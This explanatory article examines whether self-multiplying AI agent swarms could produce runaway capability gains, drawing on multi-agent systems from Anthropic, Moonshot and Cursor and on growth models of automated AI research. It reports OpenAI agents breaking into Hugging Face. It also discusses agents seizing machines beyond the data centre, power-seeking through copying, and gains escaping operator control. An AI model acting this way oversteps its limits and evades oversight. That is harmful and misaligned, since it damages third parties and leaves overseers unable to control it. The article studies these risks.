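# Whether AI agents that create and direct other agents could set off a coordination explosion in a data centre

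## What a coordination explosion would be

A coordination explosion would be a sudden, large rise in what a group of AI agents can do, caused by the way they multiply, specialise and work together. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Some agents can now start other agents, give them parts of a task and collect the results. A large data centre has room for a great many agents at once. Researchers disagree about what such a group could become, and a coordination explosion is the extreme possibility. A search found no source that uses the phrase as an established term. Related terms in the literature include "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "swarm", which do not all mean the same thing.

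Suppose an agent in a data centre is asked to make AI models cheaper to train. It starts ten other agents, and each of those starts ten more, which makes 111 in total. After four more rounds, there are over a million. Along the way the agents specialise. Some propose changes to the training code, some run experiments, some check other agents' work, and all of them write their findings to a store that the rest can read.

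In a coordination explosion, a group of AI agents would become able to do much more than before within a short time, and the gain would come from the agents multiplying and organising. A company that doubled its output by buying twice as many chips would not meet this definition. Running a million agents would not be enough either, since they might repeat one another's experiments, queue for the same chips, or produce more findings than any of them could read and combine.

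### The parts of a swarm

Each agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot run a program or keep a record of earlier work by itself. The code around it, called the scaffold, sends the model its instructions, carries out the commands it writes, adds the results to the text and sends all of the text back for the next step. The scaffold also stores the agent's memory and connects the agent to other agents.

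One of those commands may be a request to start another agent. The new agent, called a subagent, receives its own instructions, does part of the task and returns a result. An agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results is an orchestrator. One agent can be both, as in the example above, where each of the ten agents in the first batch is a subagent of the original and an orchestrator for ten more. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe this nesting in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. An agent with a hard problem starts copies of itself, gives them different subtasks and combines their results, and a copy that meets a subproblem it cannot solve alone can do the same.

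People use "copy" to mean two things. Usually the new agent runs on the same trained model as its parent but starts with a blank memory and fresh instructions, and a "specialist" may differ from its siblings only in those instructions. A fuller copy also includes the parent's memory. Digital systems allow both, as the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out, and an operator can halt a copy and resume it later without loss. No human organisation can do that with its staff. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which applies a model of population growth to AI, also counts as new members existing systems that a population of agents recruits.

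A swarm is many agents, often copies of one model, that work at once and can exchange information. *Ecology of AI Agents* reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 concurrent agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A swarm may or may not have an orchestrator. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had none and organised themselves into teams. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, reports a comparison with bees, which divide up their tasks without direction from a queen. The comparison fits the division of labour, but it also suggests a single mind with a single purpose, which the definition of a swarm doesn't require.

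### Four claims inside one word

Someone who predicts an explosion among agents may be making any of these claims, or all of them at once:

1. The number of agents rises fast.
2. The collective can do what no member can do alone.
3. The gain feeds on itself.
4. The gain is sudden and stays in one operator's hands.

Increasing the number of agents is the easy part, because a short program can keep starting them until the data centre's chips are all in use. A million idle agents would make the claim about numbers true without adding anything to what the collective can do.

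It is also unremarkable for a collective to outdo its members. Large companies build things that none of their employees could build alone, and AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* treats them as strong examples of collective intelligence. When a group of agents outdoes a single agent, the gain may be in speed or in ability. A hundred agents may finish in a day what one would finish in a hundred days, or they may solve a problem that one would never solve, however long it ran. Some gains are hard to classify. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* mentions that a swarm might get round the limit on how much text a model can take in at once (its context window), because each member can hold a different part of the material. A single agent that kept good notes might manage the same thing slowly. It is often hard to tell from a swarm's success alone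 which kind of gain produced it.

Any argument for an explosion depends mostly on the claim that the gain produces further gains. This could happen in two ways. The agents could improve the models and scaffolds on which they and their successors run, or a larger population could get hold of more computing power and so grow larger still. *Ecology of AI Agents* models the second kind of growth and takes "cryptojacking", in which hackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, as a precedent. Inside one data centre the stock of chips is fixed in the short run, so this kind of growth stops fairly soon unless the operator assigns the agents more machines or the agents take over machines elsewhere.

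"Sudden" has no agreed measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes his scale, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a looser test in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They require that AI speed up AI progress so much that years of advances fit into months or less. A process that passes their test could still be moderate on Bostrom's scale. How sudden the change seems also depends on who is observing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the acceleration could take place inside laboratories before the resulting systems have much effect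 on the economy, in which case the change would seem abrupt to outsiders even though laboratory staff had watched it happen steeply but continuously.

The speed of a gain does not determine whether one operator keeps it. A method for organising agents could leak to rivals within weeks, even if its inventor found it quickly. A slow gain could stay with one company for years if only that company had the chips to use it. Chan and colleagues list the spread of capabilities as one of the things that could preserve checks on power. Even if the operator keeps the gain to itself, the agents may not do what the operator wants.

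### One-off jumps and self-sustaining loops

Suppose half the work in a swarm of a thousand agents duplicates work done elsewhere in the swarm. An orchestrator adds a shared task list, which ends the duplication and doubles useful output, perhaps within the hour. Output then stays at that level because there is no duplication left to remove. This is a one-off jump, a rise in capability that happens once, when agents become better organised. It may be very large and sudden, and an observer who saw only the first hour could not distinguish it from the start of a coordination explosion.

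Reinvesting the gain does not by itself change this. Suppose the swarm uses its extra capacity to find further savings, and each round adds half as much output as the one before: 50 per cent of the original output, then 25, then 12.5. This feedback can continue forever, but output will never exceed twice its starting level.

In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that every improvement doubles the swarm's output, and that the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Mathematically, the swarm would go through infinitely many doublings by the end of the second year. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth, the mathematical term for growth whose rate rises with the quantity that is growing. In exponential growth the rate is constant, so the doublings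 would keep arriving every twelve months. No physical process can complete an infinite series of doublings, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S long before that point. Nobody knows how high the curve would get before it bent. That depends on whether research effort grows faster than new discoveries become harder to make, a relationship that economists express in a growth equation.

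The same distinction applies to better organisation. Genewein and colleagues separate the one-shot scaling of a collective on a fixed budget, where friction and communication overhead eventually cancel the benefit of size, from what they call cooperative recursive self-improvement. In the latter, specialisation saves resources, and the collective reinvests them in more members and new specialisms, which produce further savings. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this would be a major or a minor force among AI systems. A demonstration that a swarm of a hundred well-organised agents beats a hundred disorganised ones is consistent with a single jump and doesn't show whether further gains would follow.

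### More minds or better minds

A collective can also grow in the number of its members and in the quality of each. A few writers use "quantity explosion" for a process in which the number of agents rises exponentially while the intelligence of each stays roughly constant, and "intelligence explosion" for the reverse. They borrow the contrast from an economic model of family size, in which parents choose between having more children and educating each child better. An agent that wanted more power would face a similar choice. Improving itself might require special data and a lot of computing power, and might also alter its goals or break it. Making copies could be an easier first step, and the copies could then work together on the improvement.

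More agents and more capable agents both require computing power from the same chips. Software that halves the computing power a model needs makes room for twice as many agents on the same hardware, without making any of them more intelligent. A more capable model may need more computing power per agent, so fewer fit. The two kinds of growth also call for different precautions. If only the number grows, the agents are of a kind people have already studied, and the priority is containment. If quality grows, each generation is partly unfamiliar, and earlier tests of the agents' behaviour may no longer apply.

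### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the self-sustaining loop. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that a sufficiently good machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (some citations give 1966), turned this into an argument, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers later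 described the idea as a series of generations of machines, each creating a more intelligent one.

Good's word "unquestionably" overstates how surely better machines would lead to an explosion. A machine might design a successor that is only slightly better, that successor might make a still smaller improvement, and the gains would then fade, as the savings did in the example above. Good's argument shows that a loop could exist, but not how strong it would be. The argument also needs only one machine, so it does not depend on how many there are or how they are organised.

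Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves by adding more of them or organising them better. It does best on tasks that divide into parts that can be done in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives finding a fact on the internet as an example of a task that divides poorly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one.

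Bostrom requires the collective form to vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains, so a swarm that equalled a good research laboratory would fall well short. Existing organisations also pose a difficulty for anyone who expects an explosion. Companies and states have long been able to do what no individual can, and they reorganise themselves and reinvest the proceeds, yet none has exploded in Good's sense. Anyone who argues that agents could do so therefore has to identify something that agents have and companies lack. The most likely candidate is copying. A company cannot duplicate its best engineer with all her experience, give the duplicates a shared memory, or edit the engineer herself.

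### Three views and where they part

Chan and colleagues think AI systems could multiply the research workforce, that this workforce could build better AI systems, and that the cycle could compress years of progress into months. Evans and colleagues hold that intelligence has always come from social organisation. They therefore expect the next great rise in intelligence to come from richer societies of agents and people, and reject the picture of a single mind that improves itself. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents lets a system solve many problems faster, but brings rapidly diminishing gains in the range of problems it can solve.

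None of them disputes that agents can become numerous, but they disagree about what another agent adds. Chan and colleagues treat it as additional research labour, which has diminishing returns because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and some work is hard to divide, though improvements in the agents may more than offset this. Naam expects returns to fall too steeply for that, unless someone finds a much better way to divide hard problems among agents. Evans and colleagues put less weight on the number of agents than on how they are organised through hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement.

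The two also depend on different conditions. The runaway research workforce needs agents that can build better agents, along with enough computing power and fast enough experiments to keep the cycle going. A gain from organisation could occur even if the members never improve, provided there are good ways of working together to discover. Evans and colleagues compare the growth of intelligence to that of a city, with billions of people taking part alongside the agents. If they are right about where intelligence comes from, the collective could become far more capable gradually, without the gain belonging to one operator.

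## How agents create, specialise and direct other agents

When an agent requests a subagent, its scaffold starts a new model session with the instructions the agent wrote. Whether this is worth doing depends on how good the instructions are and how many of the subagent's findings reach the agent that started it.

### One delegated task, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example in detail. The system answers research questions for users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A request of this kind goes through seven steps:

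1. The orchestrator works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens (word fragments), and anything beyond that gets cut off, so an unsaved plan could disappear halfway through the task.
2. It divides the question and writes a brief for each part.
3. It starts the subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each begins with an empty context apart from its brief.
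4. Each subagent searches the web, judges what it finds and adjusts its next search accordingly.
5. Each subagent condenses its findings and returns them.
6. The orchestrator combines the findings and looks for gaps. If there are any, it starts more subagents or changes the plan.
7. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources, and the user receives the result.

A good brief states an objective, a format for the answer, which tools and sources to use, and where the subtask ends. Early versions of the orchestrator wrote much shorter briefs. Given one that amounted to "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Some early versions also started 50 subagents for a simple question. To prevent this, Anthropic's engineers put rules of thumb in the prompt: one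 agent to find a fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. But single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A good part of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, regardless of how the agents divided the work. Anthropic more or less accepts this, writing that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens to solve the problem.

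### What each hand-over loses

A subagent works only from its brief, which does not include the user's earlier messages, the reasoning behind the plan or the other subagents' briefs unless the orchestrator copies them in.

More information is lost when subagents report back. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a swarm, built by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which the orchestrator receives the outputs relevant to the task but not the full record of how each subagent reached them. It doesn't see most of the failed searches and half-followed leads. If a subagent lists eight board members for a company, the orchestrator cannot tell whether the names came from this year's filing or an old news page unless the subagent includes the source in its summary. With several layers of agents, each layer summarises the summaries of the layer below.

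Anthropic compares this to the game of telephone. As a partial remedy, it recommends that subagents save their work to files and send back only a short reference, so that the original stays intact and any agent can open it. Another remedy is to ask agents to report more than their results. According to a summary by the blogger akillness, the hand-overs in a swarm built by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, include notes, concerns and any departures from the plan.

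Anthropic's orchestrator also lost time because it waited for each batch of subagents to finish before doing anything else. It could not redirect a subagent that had misinterpreted its instructions, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and one slow search could delay the whole system.

### Why agents delegate anyway

Subagents are attractive mainly because a single agent's context window is limited. Suppose that finding the board members of 70 companies means reading 20,000 tokens of web pages for each company (the figures are invented). One agent would have to read 1.4 million tokens, seven times what Anthropic's orchestrator could hold. If 70 subagents do the reading and each returns 500 tokens, the orchestrator reads only 35,000.

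Wilson Lin gives a similar explanation for Cursor's swarms in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. He pictures a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. A single agent has to keep the goal, its current position and the details of the current leaf in its context at once, and Lin thinks this is why single agents drift on long tasks. In a swarm, the planning agents never see the low-level detail, while the agents that carry out the work never need the whole plan. He suspects that this division matters more to the success of swarms than working in parallel does.

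Moonshot's results give his suspicion some support. On BrowseComp, a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6 per cent and a swarm scored 78.4. But K2.5 reached 74.9 without a swarm when Moonshot added context management, which compresses or throws away old history as the context window fills up. That gain was about four-fifths as large as the swarm's. The swarm's advantage could shrink if single agents learned to manage their own contexts better.

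### What it means for an agent to specialise

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models act as orchestrators, lists four things an orchestrator sets when it starts a subagent: a description of its role, the model it runs on, the tools it can use, and its local context (the subtask and any background that comes with it). The orchestrator can use any of these to specialise the subagent.

The role description is the easiest part of an agent to change. In the experiments in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), groups of eight agents that chose their own roles came up with 5,006 different ones. Moonshot also reports a great variety of specialists in its swarm, all based on K2.5. A "security reviewer" and a "database expert" created this way have the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and the same knowledge. Each has a prompt that directs its attention to one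 part of the job. The prompt can make an agent more careful about security, but it cannot add any knowledge of security that the model didn't already have.

Tools and memory make a bigger difference. An agent with access to a company's internal messages can answer questions that an agent with only web search cannot. The agents in Lin's swarm write and edit a folder he calls a Field Guide, which the scaffold shows to every new agent. Its length is limited, so the agents have to choose what to keep. The model's weights don't change as the swarm works. The guide is meant to record surprises so that later agents don't run into them again.

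Some operators also give different roles to different models. The Decoder reports that Cursor found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for programming. Specialists with their own weights, trained for one job, are rarer. Pathways AI describes a hypothetical company where each department has agents that learn from the day's work through a nightly update to their weights. The company then merges the updated models by averaging them. Such agents would differ as experienced employees do. One open problem is that a model may forget old knowledge as it learns new things.

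Most specialists are the same model with different briefs, so an orchestrator can create one in seconds by writing a role description, whereas a firm may need years to train an expert. But a hundred such specialists may share the same blind spots. Cursor tried to reduce this problem among its code-reviewing agents by varying what they saw and which model they ran on. Some reviewers read the full record of a worker's actions, some read only its output, and others saw only the code. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but several kinds together caught more.

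### Three ways to arrange the agents

In a fixed hierarchy, people decide in advance which agents exist and who reports to whom. Dochkina cites ChatDev, a research system that is modelled on a software company and passes work through a fixed series of roles. The operator knows what each agent is for and where to look when something fails. But a structure designed for one task may not suit the next.

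*SwarmBench* tests orchestrators that decide during a task how many subagents to start and what each should do. This lets the structure fit the task, but it relies on the orchestrator's judgement. Anthropic's 2025 system was a compromise in which the model chose the subagents but people gave it rules of thumb for how many to use. These rules show how far the model's judgement fell short at the time.

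Agents can also work as peers that exchange messages, with no leader at the start. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked this way. Pathways AI puts the number at 1,200 agents, which sent over 70,000 messages through a shared board. Some agents became leaders, mostly those that had found useful information and shared it. Many of the peers also started subagents, so one swarm can contain more than one arrangement.

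Peers can also hinder one another. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in a video game. After zombies killed many of them on the first night, the agents abandoned many of their ambitious early projects and turned to administration. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to look after one piece of fertiliser for one block of wheat.

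Dochkina compared several arrangements on the same tasks, which included planning a company's move to a new security system. Her first trial used eight agents running a small model, and an AI judge scored the results out of 1. A coordinator that assigned all the roles scored 0.640. When the agents chose roles simultaneously, with only a record of past roles, they duplicated one another's work and scored 0.503. When they announced their intentions first, they did little better, scoring 0.510. Agents scored highest, 0.724, when they took turns in a fixed order, each reading the finished work of those before it and then choosing a role or sitting out. With 16 agents and a stronger model, taking turns again beat the coordinator, by 0.875 to 0.767.

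When agents chose their own roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than with assigned roles, while GLM-5, which Dochkina counts as less capable, did almost 10 per cent worse. The AI judge marked plans on qualities such as completeness and coherence, so a plan could score well without anyone testing whether it would work. Taking turns is also slower than working in parallel, because each agent has to wait for the one before it, and would be impractical for most purposes in a swarm of thousands. The more useful finding for large swarms is that agents benefited from seeing finished work but hardly at all from hearing what others intended to do.

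### How models came to be trained for teamwork

Anthropic's engineers improved how their agents worked together in 2025 mainly by rewriting prompts. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its K2.5 model to delegate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward.

It is hard to know which agents in a team deserve the reward, because some subagents may have done poor work even when the final answer is correct, or good work when it is wrong. Moonshot avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator, which learned to get good results from subagents running on fixed, earlier versions of the model.

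The orchestrator earned reward for a good final answer, with smaller bonuses for starting subagents and for subtasks that the subagents completed. Without a bonus for starting subagents, it could end up doing all the work itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. With that bonus alone, it could earn reward by starting many subagents that had nothing useful to do, which the bonus for completed subtasks was meant to prevent. Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final answer.

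Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps" in each attempt. The critical steps in a stage of a task are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent, and the task's total is the sum over all stages. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 10 and 40 steps. The stage has 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, so that each subagent takes 20 steps, the stage has 21. Starting more subagents reduces the total only if the slowest one then takes fewer steps.

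The trained swarm scored 79.0 per cent on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from many sources, compared with 72.7 for a single K2.5 agent, and reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster. On a test that Moonshot had designed to reward parallel work, the swarm scored 58.3 per cent and a single agent 41.6. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, lists swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor K2.6, but treats these figures as company claims that outsiders cannot reproduce. K2.5 is the only industrial system it covers whose maker has openly described training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

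OpenAI has disclosed less, and its training seems to have had a different aim. Understanding AI draws on 2026 interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built systems that played poker and the board game Diplomacy. Brown said that OpenAI now trains its models partly in environments with other agents, gives them messaging tools, and encourages them to pursue objectives together. Unlike K2.5's subagents, which only report upwards, these agents learn to deal with one another directly.

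Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and he said that messages from other agents distracted them and that they seemed to prefer working by themselves. He also thought the field had spent too long on methods that needed a lot of guidance and would not scale. He attributed the training's eventual success mostly to models becoming more general and more powerful. Understanding AI suspects that something else also changed, which Brown did not disclose. His account makes clear that OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate before they worked together at Hugging Face.

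### Cursor's swarms

Cursor has described in unusual detail how it developed its swarms. Its figures are a vendor's claims, since the company tested its own product and chose what to publish. However, its posts also report many failures.

The first large project, in early 2026, was a web browser written from scratch. Cursor began with agents of equal standing that coordinated through a shared file. According to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of Cursor's first post, this led to bottlenecks, and the agents avoided risk. In a later design, one agent both directed the work and carried it out. It had too much to do and, according to akillness's summary, went to sleep, delegated little and declared the job finished too early.

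The design that worked was a hierarchy. A root planner was responsible for the whole goal and wrote no code. Sub-planners divided the goal into smaller and smaller parts, and workers carried out one task each and returned the results. Willison (2026), an independent software writer, adds that at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether the project was complete. Cursor also tried an integrator, which checked the workers' code and settled conflicts between them, but removed it because it slowed everything down.

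Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system ran for a week and made most of the changes to the browser's code without human help. At its peak, it made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) an hour. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors because requiring every commit to be correct held up the other agents. Lin later conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

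For the next test, Cursor gave a redesigned swarm the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it recreate the program in the programming language Rust. The agents had no internet access and no copy of SQLite or its tests. Cursor then measured what share of millions of test queries the new program answered correctly. It also ran the old swarm on the same task with the same models and time limit.

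Lin lists what had gone wrong in the old swarm and what Cursor changed:

- Planners that didn't know about each other built the same component twice. Cursor now tells planners to make the design decisions themselves and never to leave the same question to two branches.
- Planners that did know about each other kept reversing each other's changes. They now record decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles any contradictions.
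- Workers whose changes collided either overwrote the other agent's work or gave up their own. A neutral agent now resolves the conflict.
- Some files grew so large that everyone collided in them. Workers can now flag such a file, which blocks new changes until an outside agent has split it up.
- Agents avoided changing core code even when it needed changing. They may now break it on purpose if they leave a note explaining why, and agents whose work stops functioning as a result read the note and adapt.

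The neutral agent resembles the integrator that Cursor had earlier removed from the browser swarm. The company then thought that workers could settle conflicts themselves, but it evidently changed its mind.

The difference between the swarms was greatest when both used the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Under two hours, then paused by Cursor | Four hours |
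| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for the same language | 9 |

The old swarm made 68,000 commits before Cursor stopped it, working at about 70 times the new swarm's pace, and Lin thinks most of them were wasted effort. Cursor had also built a new code storage system that could handle around 1,000 commits a second. The new swarm made only about 1,000 commits in its first two hours with Grok 4.5, so the extra capacity contributed little to its success in that run. Its agents also collided less often, which probably helped a lot.

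Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm's databases passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, against 11 to 77 per cent for the old swarm's, and all four of the new versions eventually passed every test. The cost varied far more than the quality. The run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565. The run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, of which only $411 went on the workers. Lin concludes that a large task needs the best models at only a few points, such as when first dividing the work and making the main design decisions.

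The experiment compares two ways of organising a swarm, so it doesn't show whether a swarm does better than one agent. Choosing SQLite also gave the agents two advantages they would not have with a new product. Its manual is unusually complete, and its source code is public, so the models had very probably seen that code in training, even though Cursor withheld it during the test.

Even so, the same models did much better in the same time once they were better organised, a one-off jump of the kind a swarm can get from reorganising. Cursor's engineers made these changes by studying the failed runs and adjusting the prompts and scaffold between runs. Cursor had wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but under the same prompts its agents went into runaway spirals that no other model had produced. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts for that model, so it went back to GPT-5.5.

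## The case that multiplied AI researchers would set off a runaway

If agents could do both the work that Cursor's engineers did on their swarm and the research that goes into new models, each improvement would help produce the next. A better algorithm would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers would find further improvements sooner.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because this loop can run quickly. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost as soon as it exists, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Similar loops already exist, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But people have always done much of the work in each round, and better tools don't create more engineers. Chan and colleagues think AI could be different because it would take over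 a growing share of the research, so each gain in software would speed up more of the work.

### How many researchers the chips could run

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known description of such a workforce, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". As Naam recounts, Amodei imagines millions of AI minds that work much faster than people, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner across many fields. Naam stresses that the intelligence of each mind is crucial to the premise, so millions of mediocre agents would not fit it.

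Chan and colleagues estimate the number of AI researchers from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this average gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ.

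The estimate is for future systems that match human experts, and it assumes they will cost about as much to run as today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers. Even a tenth of the lowest figure, though, would be far more researchers than any AI company has.

Going from thousands of researchers to millions would be a one-off jump. Chan and colleagues argue that it could matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. But adding researchers may affect progress less than removing them. A laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its staff would have to drop valuable projects, while one that grew tenfold might already have started its best ones.

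For a runaway to happen, the workforce must keep growing after the jump. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at full automation, the workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years if software efficiency just kept improving at its current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether such growth would speed up progress or only stop it from slowing depends on two numbers.

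### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, meaning roughly how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, and let N stand for the number of AI researchers. The growth rate of A is the percentage by which it rises each month. In the usual model, this rate depends on N and A as follows:

growth rate of A ∝ N^λ × A^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how strongly progress responds to more workers. Doubling the researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers progress at half the pace once software is twice as good.

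The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe technology in general. Economists call the two effects "stepping on toes", where researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, and "fishing out", where the easiest ideas are found first. If the number of researchers stays constant, A's percentage growth rate keeps falling. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too.

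As software becomes more efficient, a fixed stock of chips can run proportionally more AI researchers. N therefore rises in proportion to A, and A can take the place of N in the equation:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

When software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of the remaining problems divides it by 2^β. The growth rate rises with every doubling if λ is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

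Two hypothetical cases show how much the results can differ. In both, the first doubling of software quality takes a year and the chips stay the same.

| | Accelerating (λ = 1, β = 0.5) | Fading (λ = 0.5, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 34 months |
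| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 48 months |
| All five | 34 months | 135 months |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, because the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. In the fading case, each takes 41 per cent longer. Both cases have the same feedback, in which AI researchers improve the software they run on, and in both their number grows 32-fold over the five doublings. So proof that AI systems were building better AI systems without help would not show that a runaway had begun. An observer would also need to know whether each doubling was taking less time than the last on the same chips.

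The nearest historical precedent for the accelerating case is the human population. Ord cites a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over roughly the last million years, population grew faster as it became larger. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. This loop was slow partly because people, unlike agents, take decades to raise and educate the next generation.

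### Estimates of the two exponents

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth wrote one of the most cited versions of this argument in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. They describe a workforce equivalent to "millions of top-notch human researchers". In their illustrative model, as Naam explains it, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which amounts to setting λ at 1. As AI becomes more efficient, the same hardware can run more researchers, but each software improvement becomes harder to find. With λ at 1, growth accelerates if β is below 1.

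Chan and colleagues use the same equation but take both exponents from historical data. They average Ho and Whitfill's 2025 central estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Naam's reading of the paper is therefore correct. Doubling "effective labour" at a given level of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^1.40, or about 2.6.

The equation has a single variable for "effective labour", which covers both the number of researchers and their quality. Chan and colleagues consider two ways software might improve. Existing systems could need less computing power, so the company could run more of them on the same chips, or training could become more efficient, so the company could get more capable systems from the same chips. They convert gains in training efficiency into an equivalent number of researchers by assuming that the number rises in direct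 proportion to that efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord takes A as a measure of efficiency only, and says the result is more precisely a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

With these exponents, λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone is improving the efficiency of training. The second would take about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

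The 17 months begin when AI systems have fully automated AI research, which has not yet happened. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. And the two models are less independent than they look, because Davidson and Eth both co-wrote the 2026 paper.

Few people expect automation to arrive in every part of research at once. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several sectors in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. They find that automation can offset diminishing returns through a technological feedback loop and a financial one, in which higher output pays for further research. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks remained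 hard to automate. They add that nobody has data on which tasks those would be or how much they would hold back the rest.

### How well the numbers hold up

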